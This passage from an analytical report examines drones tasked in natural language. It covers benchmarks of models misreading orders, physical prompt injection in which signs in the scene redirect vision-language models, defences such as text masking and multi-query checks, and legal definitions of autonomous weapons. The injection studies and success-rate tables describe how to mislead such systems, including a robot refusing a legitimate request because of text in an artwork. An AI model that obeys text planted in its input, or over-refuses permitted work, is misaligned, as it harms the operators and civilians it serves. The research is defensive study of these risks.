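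That second figure may reflect a model relying less on the words, rather than understanding unfamiliar tasks better. Watts and Cui cite an earlier test, LIBERO-PRO, in which robots performed as well with nonsensical instructions as with sensible ones because they repeated a memorised movement. *Colosseum V2* (2026) suggests that a model called ACT may have a similar problem. In its single-arm tests, paraphrasing the instruction lowered ACT's success rate by an average of 0.3%, compared with 19% for π0.5. A test that only rephrases orders would therefore give the highest score to a system that ignores them. The test also needs orders that sound similar but mean different things, such as "stop the trucks" and "stop at the trucks".

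In one set of experiments, the error occurred after the model had correctly interpreted the words. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that replacing a single internal feature while a model worked from a paraphrased instruction removed 96.8% of the difference the paraphrase had made to its predicted movements and raised its success rate from 60% to 96%. The part of the model that handles language had evidently kept the right task, but the part that produces actions had mishandled it. A weapon with the same fault might restate an officer's order correctly and then do something else.

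Watts and Cui propose standardizing the wording of instructions, much as armies do with people. A language model wrote 10 to 20 rules based on which phrases had worked. One rule was to keep "plate" and never change it to "dish". Rewriting each instruction under these rules raised the success rate of an older model, π0, by 16% to 27% in relative terms on tasks that weren't used to develop the rules.

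Radio orders are usually short for good reason, but short orders are also a risk. *VagueBench* (2026) reports that robots and similar agents often go wrong when an instruction leaves out inessential context, even if it still says enough to do the task.

### Matching the words to the scene

A model can misinterpret even an unambiguous phrase when it tries to match it to what a camera shows. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

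The questions were adapted from ones that some model had already failed, so the error rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The gap between the two scores matters more for a weapon. If a system understands 97% of orders and its errors are independent, it has only about a 54% chance of getting 20 orders in a row right. One successful demonstration also gives little assurance that the system will succeed on the next attempt, or when the same order names a different village.

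*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) counts the visual mistakes of recent models on 387 tasks. The models misjudged size, distance or fit 137 times, and 102 times they treated objects that overlapped in the image as if they were lined up in space. Running the models as agents reduced the mistakes about size, distance or fit to 105, but the overlap mistakes only to 101. From a low-flying drone, a truck a kilometre beyond the village can appear to be among its houses, and one on the near bank can appear to be on the bridge. A map and a good position estimate would help more here than a better reading of the order.

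An order can be ambiguous only because of what is in the scene. For example, "the ridge" is unclear if the drone's camera shows two ridges. Yet *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) found that models deciding whether a question was too unclear to answer relied on its wording rather than on the scene. Larger models and better prompts helped only superficially.

Drones that follow route directions in words have also done badly. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), a review, cites a success rate of 5.1% for the best models in one comparison and attributes it to both ambiguous language and unfamiliar surroundings. It doesn't separate the effects of the two, so the figure can't show how much it would help to give clearer orders.

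### Tests with military material

The closest test to the fuel-truck problem is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which concerns planning documents. It gave 20 models ten fictional crises, each described in ten to twelve documents, including orders, intelligence and legal annexes. The models had to write the brief that a military staff uses to start planning, and another model graded the briefs against 1,257 points written by experts. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the points right.

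The models did best with what the documents stated. Across all the models, briefs included 58.1% of the desired points stated in a single document, but 33.4% of those a planner would have to infer. The models did relatively well on constraints, at 72%. About six in ten of the missed points were plain omissions, so an officer could find nothing wrong in a brief and not notice that it had left out the need to preserve the bridge.

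No human planners wrote briefs for comparison, so a real staff might do better or worse than 62% under the same 3,000-word limit. Experts also don't fully agree on what counts as adequate. When four trained planners graded the same points, their agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*WARBENCH* (2026) tested decisions in 136 military scenarios while removing or contradicting some of the information. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when 40% of the information was missing, and to 0.48 when 40% of the reports were contradictory. Commanders would also decide worse on bad information, but the larger second drop suggests that the model handled missing information better than contradictory reports. This is consistent with the weakness on conflicting evidence in tests like the flight-booking one.

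Knowledge of the rules seems to be less of a problem. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, both already old, scored 95.4%, while the small Mistral 7B scored 81.1%. Each question identified the relevant rule and offered three answers. On a mission, a model would first have to notice that a rule applied.

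### A model or a tired soldier?

Supporters of these systems can reply that people misread orders too, especially when they haven't slept, and that newer models resolve ambiguity better. Some evidence supports them. In the *AM-Bench* experiment, agents kept to the limits in 98.7% of runs when the instructions were complete. A model doesn't get tired or angry, and it can apply a stated 500-metre limit to every truck. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) also found that people working together on a task hardly ever asked directly about unclear references, whereas a language model sometimes did.

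Models have improved unevenly, though, at stopping when they should. Liu and colleagues found that later Claude and Gemini models were better at this by 13 and 22 percentage points, but that within the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, models got worse at holding back as they got better at completing tasks. The models tested predate GPT-6 Astra, so the pattern may have changed. A model's error can also affect more units than a person's, because a hundred drones with the same model may all misread an order in the same way, while an exhausted sergeant may misread it for one squad.

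None of these experiments compares models with soldiers on the same orders. A convincing trial would give identical orders, maps and video to rested soldiers, to soldiers who had missed a night's sleep, and to the system. The officers who wrote the orders would record in advance which outcomes they would accept, including whether the bridge may fall. The trial would include rephrased orders, orders with a limit left out, and trucks that turn back halfway. It would count wrong strikes and the useful and useless questions that the soldiers and the system asked.

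The test would also have to be large. If a system made no serious error in 300 independent trials, testers could be 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors was below about 1% under those conditions. Running one order 300 times wouldn't be enough, because the system might simply have learned to read that order correctly.

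## Can text or images in the scene mislead the system?

A drone looking for fuel trucks also films company names on lorries, road signs and perhaps a word painted on a hospital roof. A vision-language model can read much of this text, which is often useful. But an officer's order also reaches the model as words, so the model may follow a sign as if the officer had written it. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text or imagery in its input as an instruction.

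### One channel for orders and pictures

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe a vision-language model as

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

Here p is the order and I is the camera image. The functions f_t and f_v turn them into vectors of the same kind, and the language model f_l combines these to produce the output y. If the image contains a sign, the sign's meaning can enter f_l along with the order's. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) points out that words in a picture don't reliably show who wrote them, so the model has no principled basis for following or ignoring them.

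*QuISE* (2026), a paper on defences, distinguishes text that a model treats as evidence from text that it treats as an instruction. A misleading word on a water tanker could make the model identify the tanker as a fuel truck while still following its original order. An instruction on a roadside board could make the model abandon the search, even if it has identified every vehicle correctly.

Older deceptions don't depend on the system reading text. Camouflage hides a vehicle, and a decoy such as an inflatable tank imitates one. An adversarial patch is a pattern computed to confuse a neural network, and it usually means nothing to a person.

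Pixel changes can be even less noticeable. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) altered a photograph of a tank so slightly that it looked the same to people, but an open model described it as an ambulance. They needed full access to the model's image encoder, and they altered a digital file, not a physical tank. In a wider test on everyday pictures, they tried to make four models describe a scene the researchers had chosen, with success rates from 2% to 47%.

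Such changes often fail on other models. In an experiment by Chang and colleagues, the changes worked 94% of the time on the model the researchers had computed them for, but at most 14% of the time on a second model and about 1% on GPT-4o. An attacker who uses readable text doesn't need access to a model's inner workings. A patch or a decoy can mislead a classifier with a fixed target class, but such a classifier can't follow a written order.

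### From mislabelled apples to diverted drones

In 2021, OpenAI researchers led by Goh found that CLIP, the model behind many later detectors, confused objects with the words on them (*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2021). In one example, CLIP identified an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten label (The Decoder, *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*). OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* attributes the weakness to the model's abstraction, since the same internal features can respond to a thing and to symbols for it.

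This weakness is common. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark on which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had thought the weakness was unique to CLIP.

Later experiments tested whether text could change a machine's actions. Burbano and colleagues searched for signs that would mislead GPT-4o and InternVL, a smaller open model. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested six models on a real ground vehicle. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026), Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues photographed a robot arm's workspace with a printed note in view and asked three models to plan the arm's next action.

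| Task | Setting | How often the text worked |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for an emergency landing (Burbano and colleagues) | Simulated drone images | GPT-4o 73%, InternVL 66% |
| Finding a described car from the air (same study) | Simulated drone images | GPT-4o 92%, InternVL 93% |
| Choosing a driving action (same study) | Real street photos, signs added digitally | GPT-4o 82%, InternVL 55% |
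| Landing at the end of a flight (same study) | Flight simulator | 92% |
| Stopping for an obstacle (same study) | Small real vehicle | GPT-4o 88–93%, InternVL 42–54% |
| Navigating (*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*) | Real ground vehicle | 80–98% across six models |
| Sorting fruit (Samarakoon and colleagues) | Photos of a real table; the arm didn't move | GPT-4o 27%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 29%, Qwen3-VL 5% |

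The car search most closely resembles an attack on a described target. Grounding DINO detected the cars, and a vision-language model then checked which one matched the description. The misleading text caused the system to accept a civilian car as the police car it was searching for. A drone told to find fuel trucks could make the same kind of mistake.

In the test with the small vehicle, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the obstacle and the danger of a collision, but then cited the sign as a reason to drive on. So the model can perceive a danger correctly and still produce the wrong action.

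Similarly, Samarakoon and colleagues found that the model's explanation mentioned the note in 99.9% of the successful trials. This shows that the models had read the note. Their conclusion that the models knowingly deferred to it goes a little too far, because the response format put the explanation after the decision, so the explanation may only be a justification.

When the operator spelled out the sorting rule instead of just naming a destination, the attack's success rate against Gemini rose from 21% to 41%. The researchers suggest that a stated rule gives a note something to overwrite. If this also holds for drones, an officer can't solve the problem by making the fuel-truck order more explicit.

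The success rates in the table aren't directly comparable because Burbano and colleagues optimised their signs, while Samarakoon and colleagues used a fixed set of 20 notes, some of which never worked. InternVL also chose the unsafe roof about 16% of the time with no sign present. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) warns that misleading a planner doesn't always produce the physical action, so results from photographs may overstate the danger.

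### What changes at combat range

None of these experiments used a military system. The US Air Force's research office partly funded the work by Burbano and colleagues, and Zini and colleagues worked at the defence company Thales, but both groups tested publicly available models.

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* provides the best evidence on distance, from tests with a ground vehicle. The text worked 81% to 99% of the time at one metre, depending on the model, but 5% to 36% of the time at five metres. It also worked much less often from a steep angle or when rough ground blurred the picture. A drone may be hundreds of metres away and moving fast, so the high rates in the table probably don't apply to a distant search.

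Text or images in the scene may still matter later in the flight, because a zoom lens enlarges distant text and a drone that attacks by flying into its target eventually gets close. The effect would then depend on whether the model can still change the target during the final approach. Nobody has published a test at combat distances and speeds with a real weapon's software.

Closed military software would make an attacker's work harder. Burbano and colleagues assumed the attacker could test signs on the model beforehand and knew its general instructions. An enemy may not have that chance unless they capture a drone. But if a manufacturer builds on a public model, an enemy can study that model. Zini and colleagues make this point about image encoders that several systems share.

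Several of the robot experiments used GPT-4o, and none of those in the table used a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra. Newer models may be harder to mislead, though more reasoning doesn't necessarily help. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) found that misleading text generally fooled models more often when they reasoned at length. The models in that study were judging whether pictures were AI-generated, so it provides little direct evidence about drones.

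The models in systems like Fury pass one another instructions in ordinary language, so if a drone's model copies the words on a sign into its report, the planning model receives them as text. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) found that malicious instructions delivered as text were about five times as effective against GPT-4o, and twice as effective against Claude, as those delivered in an image. Whether this could happen in Fury depends on what its vehicles report and how the planner handles those reports, which Scout AI's public descriptions don't make clear.

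### Ignoring signs, and its price

Simple defences worked well on the robot-arm photographs. Samarakoon and colleagues tried telling the model to ignore text in the scene, having it check its plan in a separate query, and covering all text before the model received the image.

| Model | No defence | Warning to ignore text | Separate check | Text covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0% |
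| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures are encouraging, but the notes were not designed to get past the defences. In *Extended to Reality*, Li and Chen (2026) tested text on objects in virtual and real surroundings and concluded that none of the defences they tried was reliable enough.

Covering text can also be dangerous because some of it is meant to protect people. In March 2022, an air strike destroyed the theatre in Mariupol where civilians were sheltering. Before the strike, the Russian word for "children" was visible on the ground outside in letters large enough to read in satellite images. A weapon that blanks out every word would miss such a warning.

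Chang and colleagues tested defenses on helpful signs as well as misleading ones. A filter that removed all instructions from images stopped the misleading signs completely, but the system then followed none of the helpful ones. Their design uses one query to list the signs and symbols in the image, another to judge whether they are relevant, and a third to make the plan. With this design, misleading signs worked about 2.5% of the time on average, and most models still followed more than 95% of the helpful ones.

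Most of these tests involved image editing and household tasks. The researchers also demonstrated the design on a real robot arm, on edited street scenes and in a simulated drone landing, where it rejected a sign because people were visibly standing on the roof. Three queries take longer than one, and the delay matters more when a drone is approaching a moving truck than when someone is editing a photo. The judge would also need military rules about which signs to respect, and an enemy would have reason to imitate those signs.

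### Limits outside the model

Engineers can also restrict what the model can change. An authenticated command channel accepts an order only if it carries a digital signature from an authorised operator. Burbano and colleagues argue that this works only in highly constrained settings, because a robot on a public street must sometimes obey a stranger, such as a worker directing traffic. Far fewer people should be entitled to give orders to a weapon, so authentication suits it better.

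*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes attacks on the task instruction itself from text placed in the surroundings. A signature proves only where an order came from, so it helps against forged orders but not against a misleading sign, which reaches the model through the drone's camera. The model may follow the sign even though the signed order is unchanged.

To prevent that, engineers can process the order separately from the camera images. Before the flight, software could translate the fuel-truck order into a formula and lock it, so that no sign could shorten the 500-metre distance from the village. During the flight, the vision model would only output labels and positions. A misleading word could still cause a wrong label, but it couldn't add the bridge to the list of targets.

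A second sensor might catch some of these errors. Radar can't detect a painted word, so if a sign made the vision model report a truck where there was only a wall, radar could show that no truck was there. It would be less useful for telling a water tanker from a fuel tanker of the same shape. The car search also shows that adding a second model isn't enough, because Grounding DINO only had to find cars and didn't check whether the other model had chosen the right one. Burbano and colleagues, Chang and colleagues and Samarakoon and colleagues gave their models only camera images, so their results don't show how much a different sensor would help.

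A person who approves each strike could notice a suspicious sign if the screen shows the image and not just the label "fuel truck". Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) discuss this "fail-safe" role for humans in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*. But the person may not understand every sign. The signs in *CHAI* also worked in Chinese and Spanish, and a model may read languages its operator can't.

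Fixed rules can limit the harm from a mistake even if nobody notices it. Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation*, use a rule-based controller to fly a simulated drone, while a vision-language model only advises on the route. They didn't test the design against misleading signs. On a weapon, such a controller could serve as the runtime monitor that blocks forbidden strikes, whatever the model recommended.

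This still wouldn't prevent an enemy from making the drone stop. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists an attack that exploits a robot's safety responses to stop it from working. Researchers tested the attack in simulation and, using sound, on a real robot. A drone that halts at every apparent warning is safer for civilians but easier for an enemy to defeat.

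### Who answers for a redirected strike?

An enemy might try to make a weapon kill civilians. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute, imagines such a case in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024). One side hands out toy turtles in an occupied town. A pattern on the shells makes the occupier's automated guns classify the turtles as rifles and shoot the people carrying them. The scenario is fictional, but researchers at MIT have made a turtle that Google's image classifier identified as a rifle.

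If an enemy hacks a drone and fires it, legal responsibility passes to whoever has taken control. A deceptive pattern or sign gives the enemy influence over the weapon but not full control, so each side could claim that the other was responsible. Kwik proposes considering what the enemy knew and intended. If they handed out the turtles to get civilians killed, handing them out was itself an attack, carried out with the occupier's guns. It would violate Article 51(2) of Additional Protocol I, which prohibits attacks on civilians, and might be a war crime under Article 85(3)(a).

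By the same reasoning, someone who marks a milk tanker so that a drone will destroy it has attacked the tanker. This doesn't automatically excuse the side that launched the drone, because under Article 51(8) one side's violations don't release the other from its duties to civilians. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* argues that a state always remains responsible for the effects of its autonomous weapons, because a commander has to authorise their use. The commander's personal guilt is a separate question, and would depend partly on what they knew about the weakness. They would find it harder to plead ignorance after a second incident of the same kind.

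The enemy might instead mark a fuel truck so that the drone mistakes it for an ambulance. Misusing the red cross emblem is already illegal. If soldiers use the false protection to get close and kill, they may also commit perfidy, the betrayal of an adversary's trust in legal protection. Kwik leaves open whether deceiving a machine can count as perfidy.

Text in the scene may sometimes mislead a system even when no enemy is involved. In one demonstration by Chang and colleagues, a robot arm refused a legitimate request because the model took words in a nearby artwork as an instruction. If an ordinary advertisement caused a drone to strike the wrong truck, only the side that built and used the drone would be accountable.

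Investigators would first have to establish which of these things happened. A readable sign is easier to recognise as a possible cause than an invisible pattern, but whoever put it up can take it down. A drone that explodes on impact destroys any pictures stored on board, so unless it has already transmitted them, there may be no record of what its camera saw.

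## Is a weapon tasked in words an autonomous weapon?

Most rules that governments have written or proposed for autonomous weapons apply only to weapons that fit a definition. The main definitions, none of which mentions language, depend on whether a person or the machine picks the particular object to attack. An order in words can leave that choice to either.

### The Pentagon, the Red Cross and Geneva

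The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, "once activated", it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Lundgren and Wood, 2026, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*). A weapon that can do this is autonomous even if a supervisor can override it. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* notes that the 2012 version had "human operator". The directive's glossary defines an operator as a person, so dropping "human" does not let software that gives orders to drones count as their operator.

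Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if its designers intend it to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may find and track possible targets, point them out, time the shot and home in, as long as a person decides what to attack. The category includes fire-and-forget missiles if the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will detect only the selected targets. According to Scharre's annotated copy (2023), the directive applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. But semi-autonomous weapons don't need the special review by senior officials that many autonomous ones do, so a manufacturer has a reason to prefer that label.

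The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates it, something in its surroundings triggers the strike by matching a target profile. The US definition is similar, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) treats what the two share as the predominant view.

The states in the Geneva expert group put their own wording in paragraph 25 of their final report. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, later told a preparatory committee that they had adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. The group kept this wording, though Human Rights Watch regrets in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that other provisions were dropped in the last days.

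Paragraph 25 concerns lethal autonomous weapon systems. As Lundgren and Wood quote the final report, such a system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Russia, the United States and India had pressed for a mention of lethality in the main sentence. A companion clause keeps this from narrowing the text too much, because a system still counts if someone uses it only to injure people or destroy objects. An attack on fuel trucks with drivers in them would meet the lethality condition anyway.

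### What happened to the December clause

The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provided that a system still fits the characterization of an autonomous weapon even if "a human operator sets the parameters of the target(s)". An operator who types "fuel trucks" is setting parameters. Without this provision, a government could argue that the weapon was not autonomous because its operator had chosen the target by describing it.

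The sentence was also so broad that it could have covered a guided missile that a person had aimed at one parked truck, because the truck's exact coordinates and outline are parameters too. By June 2026 the chair had replaced it with two sentences. Under the first, a system remains covered if a human being "designs, programs or otherwise determines a set of potential targets" or their characteristics. Under the second, a system is not covered when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets.

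China wanted to delete the sentence on potential targets because it might cover ordinary missiles. The United States objected only to the words about characteristics. Its delegate said that whoever designed a target determines its characteristics, while whoever programs a weapon sets the criteria the weapon applies. "Fuel truck" is a criterion in this sense. The delegate thought the draft already covered the setting of criteria and offered to make that explicit.

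Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that the group also dropped the word "identify" from the main sentence in May 2025 and restored it that December. Sari would have left it out because, in military practice, people do some of the identifying before launch, when they build a target profile and decide how close a match must be, and the machine does the rest. A rule that depends on whether "the machine" or "the human" identifies the target is therefore unclear.

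### "A specific group of targets"

In August 2026 the main dispute was over what people must choose for a weapon to fall outside paragraph 25. According to an automatic transcript of 31 August (United Nations, 2026), the chair proposed the wording "specific target or specific group of targets". The ICRC's delegate replied that "group" could still mean a class, such as tanks in general. An operator who chose "tanks" would then have determined a group, so the weapon would not count as autonomous even if it selected the individual tanks itself.

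The ICRC proposed "group of specific targets" instead. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, Bangladesh's delegate said that the chair's wording might still let a system pick individual targets from a broader category, whereas the ICRC's would require a human to have determined each one. The chair had avoided the ICRC's wording on purpose because, he said, the word "group" adds nothing if people must choose every member individually. Russia accepted the chair's version and rejected the ICRC's.

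Pakistan's delegate made the strongest case against leaving the phrase unexplained. Armed forces usually define groups of targets by their characteristics. If such a group counts as specific, the exclusion cancels the sentence before it, and paragraph 25 "captures very little". A munition that searches a wide area for a certain kind of object would fall outside the paragraph, though weapons of that sort had worried the negotiating group from the start. Pakistan could accept the chair's wording if the record showed that characteristics alone don't make a group specific.

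Brazil objected instead that the exclusion could cover a loitering munition that searches for one specific target for hours or even days while the surroundings change. Its delegate understood the exclusion as a way to leave out fire-and-forget weapons, which fly only briefly. Brazil wanted it to apply only when people also determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Ireland called the existing text a loophole because the operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the system operates.

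Another United Nations (2026) transcript shows that the chair held paragraph 25 back from the reading on 3 September because it might still change. The next day, before the adoption, he recorded how the group understood it. According to the United Nations transcript, a specific group is one that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a formation they have identified. If they choose only a category, and the system determines which objects in it to engage, the system is covered.

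The chair's explanation met Pakistan's condition and addressed most of the ICRC's concern. It is not part of paragraph 25, so a government could later dispute it, but no delegation objected when he invited comments. He did not mention time or circumstances, so on his account a drone that spends a day looking for one particular truck is still not an autonomous weapon.

### Four orders

The definitions give different answers for some orders and the same answer for others. In all of these cases, nobody approves the individual strikes. If someone did, and made a real choice each time, that person would have selected the target and none of the three definitions would apply.

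**An operator marks a vehicle on a screen**, as Auterion's operator did with the tank in Maryland. The operator picks the vehicle, and the software only tracks it and flies the drone. The weapon is semi-autonomous under the directive and does not meet the other two definitions. If the tracker loses the vehicle behind trees and locks on to another, the guidance has failed, but nobody gave the drone the task of choosing a target.

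When an operator says "hit that truck", the software may draw a box around the truck it has matched to the words. If the operator confirms the box, the case is the same as marking the truck on the screen. Without the box, the machine has to work out which truck "that" refers to. Sari divides the legal duty to verify a target into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and "individuation", which means confirming that this object is the one to attack. An operator looking at two trucks side by side may have done all of this for one of them, but the drone still has to match the words to the right truck.

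The best reading is that the operator has determined the specific target, even though the drone may misidentify it. That reading becomes harder to defend the longer the drone takes to arrive. If it arrives 20 minutes later and looks for a white truck beside a barn, it may find a different white truck there.

When an officer gives the fuel-truck order, whether the weapon counts as autonomous depends on what the officer knows. If the officer has seen pictures of five fuel trucks parked behind the ridge and means those five, they are a particular formation, so the weapon falls outside paragraph 25 as the chair explained it and is probably semi-autonomous under the directive. If the officer has only worked out that enemy tanks must be getting fuel from somewhere behind the ridge, "the fuel trucks" means whatever fuel trucks the drones find, and paragraph 25 and the ICRC's definition both cover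 the weapon.

The 20 words are identical in both situations, so an investigator couldn't classify the weapon from a log of the order alone and would also need to know what the officer had seen. The case without pictures is more open to argument under the directive, which contains the phrase "specific target groups" but not the chair's explanation. A lawyer could claim that the kind of vehicle, the ridge and the deadline together make the group specific.

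**An officer says "hold the bridge".** This order doesn't name even a kind of target, so the system has to decide what threatens the bridge and whether to shoot at it. If it is allowed to make those decisions itself, all three definitions cover it. The ICRC's definition fits less neatly because it mentions a target profile, which the system may work out for itself, but the system still selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention.

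| Order | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC | Paragraph 25, as the chair explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking a vehicle | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not covered |
| "Hit that truck" | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not covered, however long the search lasts |
| Fuel-truck order, trucks already seen | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous if the officer chose each truck | Not covered |
| Fuel-truck order, trucks not yet seen | Autonomous, unless "specific target group" includes them | Autonomous | Covered |
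| "Hold the bridge" | Autonomous | Autonomous | Covered |

The ICRC's entry for trucks the officer has already seen follows from its August proposal. An officer who meant "that convoy" without choosing each vehicle would not have determined a group of specific targets. The same problem would arise in practice if a sixth truck joined the convoy after the pictures were taken.

### One drone, several answers

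The table classifies orders rather than the machines governments buy. One drone may be able to carry out every order in the table, so its classification could change from one order to the next. Older weapons seldom posed this difficulty. A Harpy, for example, searches for radars on every mission, so its classification stays the same.

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets by itself. A drone that can carry out the order "hold the bridge" is therefore autonomous even when its operator only types "hit that truck". For the drone to count as semi-autonomous, its manufacturer would presumably have to build a version that rejects the broader orders.

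Paragraph 25 is less clear on this point. The chair said that "is capable of" applies to the whole characterization, and that neither the purpose of a system's design nor its main function matters. But the exclusion depends on what people do in a particular attack. Taken literally, it would mean that the same drone is covered for one order and not for the next. That could work for rules about how soldiers use a weapon, which apply to one attack at a time, but not for rules about testing or buying weapons, which officials have to follow before anyone has given an order.

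### Is the orchestrator part of the weapon?

Suppose software on a laptop decides which truck each of four drones will hit, and each drone flies to its assigned truck. The laptop has no warhead and the drones don't select targets, so neither would be an autonomous weapon if considered separately. Together, however, they identify, select and engage targets. A definition that considered each device only separately would let a manufacturer avoid the rules by putting the selection software on a separate device.

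Three delegations in Geneva took views under which the laptop is part of the weapon. The June draft described a combination of weapons and "functionally integrated technological components". France's delegate said the components need not be in one place. Russia's delegate insisted on covering systems whose command-and-control elements are separate units. The American delegate preferred components "whose integrated functions enable the system" to identify, select and engage targets, to make clear that the system as a whole performs these functions.

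It is less obvious whether the orchestrator is part of the weapon if it only divides up the search area and each drone picks its own target. Each drone is then an autonomous weapon by itself, because it could identify, select and engage a target without the orchestrator, even though where the orchestrator sends it affects what it finds. New Zealand's delegate thought what mattered was whether the components work together to make those functions possible. By that standard, the orchestrator would be part of the weapon if the drones couldn't search without it, and might not be if it only saved them fuel.

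NATO's definition of a weapon system, which Lundgren and Wood quote for another purpose, is broader because it includes the related equipment, services and personnel that a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. A language model in a company's data centre could be such a service. OpenAI's model could therefore be part of the weapon system even if, as reported, it only translated orders in the Pentagon contest.

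India's delegate worried about the effect on civilian technology, since most such components have more peaceful uses than military ones. The concern is reasonable but manageable. A lorry chassis under a rocket launcher is part of a weapon, but that does not make every lorry with the same chassis a weapon.

Whether the whole system in Scout AI's test was an autonomous weapon depends on the plan the commander approved. If the plan specified one particular truck, the commander had determined the target. If the plan was to find and destroy a truck of a certain kind, the commander had approved a category and the system chose the truck.

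### "Higher-level intent and direction"

Britain used to set a much higher standard for calling a system autonomous. In a 2017 publication on unmanned aircraft, its Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing among several courses of action to bring about a desired state. The ministry added that Britain had no fully autonomous weapon systems and no intention of developing them.

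Under that definition, hardly any country had autonomous weapons. A Harpy didn't qualify because it doesn't understand why anyone wants a radar destroyed, and neither did any mine or missile-defence gun. Lundgren and Wood think the ministry chose the definition so it could reject autonomous weapons without giving anything up. They object to any definition written so that nothing yet meets it. The ministry replaced the publication in 2022 with a less strict one, though it still says that Britain has no armed autonomous aircraft and doesn't intend to develop any.

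The old wording now describes products that companies are trying to sell. The fuel-truck order contains both intent and direction, and companies build systems like Fury to act on such orders. If "understanding" means acting appropriately on such an order, language-model agents partly qualify.

The evidence that models can follow an officer's direction is much stronger than the evidence that they can follow the officer's intent. In both *AM-Bench* and *MA-Bench*, models did far better with what they had been told than with what they had to infer, and an officer's intent is largely unstated.

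A government could also deny that any machine understands anything. Lundgren and Wood themselves hold that machines only execute processes and never make decisions in the sense that matters to law or ethics. If understanding requires a mind, no inspector could test for it. If it only requires good performance, somebody has to set a pass mark, and a drone that misread half its orders would fail. It would then not count as an autonomous weapon and would escape rules meant to keep such weapons safe. The ability to interpret intent is worth measuring, but it is a bad way to decide which weapons the rules cover.

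### A demanding definition from 2022

The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed a definition of more than 100 words, which Lundgren and Wood quote and reject. It describes an autonomous weapon system as an artificial agent that can at least "change its own internal states to achieve a given goal" in a changing environment, without another agent's direct intervention. The system may also be able to change its transition rules, which determine how one state leads to the next. People deploy it to exert kinetic force on a physical entity, and it can "identify, select or attack the target" by itself, though it may be under some form of human control.

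Several of Lundgren and Wood's objections are persuasive. The words "kinetic force" exclude weapons that jam radios or attack computer networks. Because the definition depends on the purpose of a deployment, an armed drone on a reconnaissance flight would not be an autonomous weapon until someone switched it to attack. They also argue that "agent" implies responsibility for one's choices, which no machine has, though many engineers use the word without meaning that.

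Their most serious charge is that the definition makes every autonomous weapon illegal in advance. This holds for a weapon that retrains itself in the air, but not for everything the definition covers. A weapon that rewrites its own programming after launch might behave in ways nobody has tested, so it could hardly pass the checks that international law requires. But Taddeo and Blanchard's definition makes the ability to change transition rules optional. It requires only a change of internal states, which can be very modest. A drone that records "three trucks found, two still to find" has changed its internal state without changing its program. Likewise, a language model's record of a mission grows during the flight while its trained parameters stay the same.

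Taddeo and Blanchard's definition is also less narrow than Lundgren and Wood suggest, because of the word "or". Auterion's quadcopters attacked the tank by themselves once a person had selected it by marking it on a screen, so they could arguably count as autonomous weapons under this definition, while all three official definitions leave them out.

### One definition or a set of modules?

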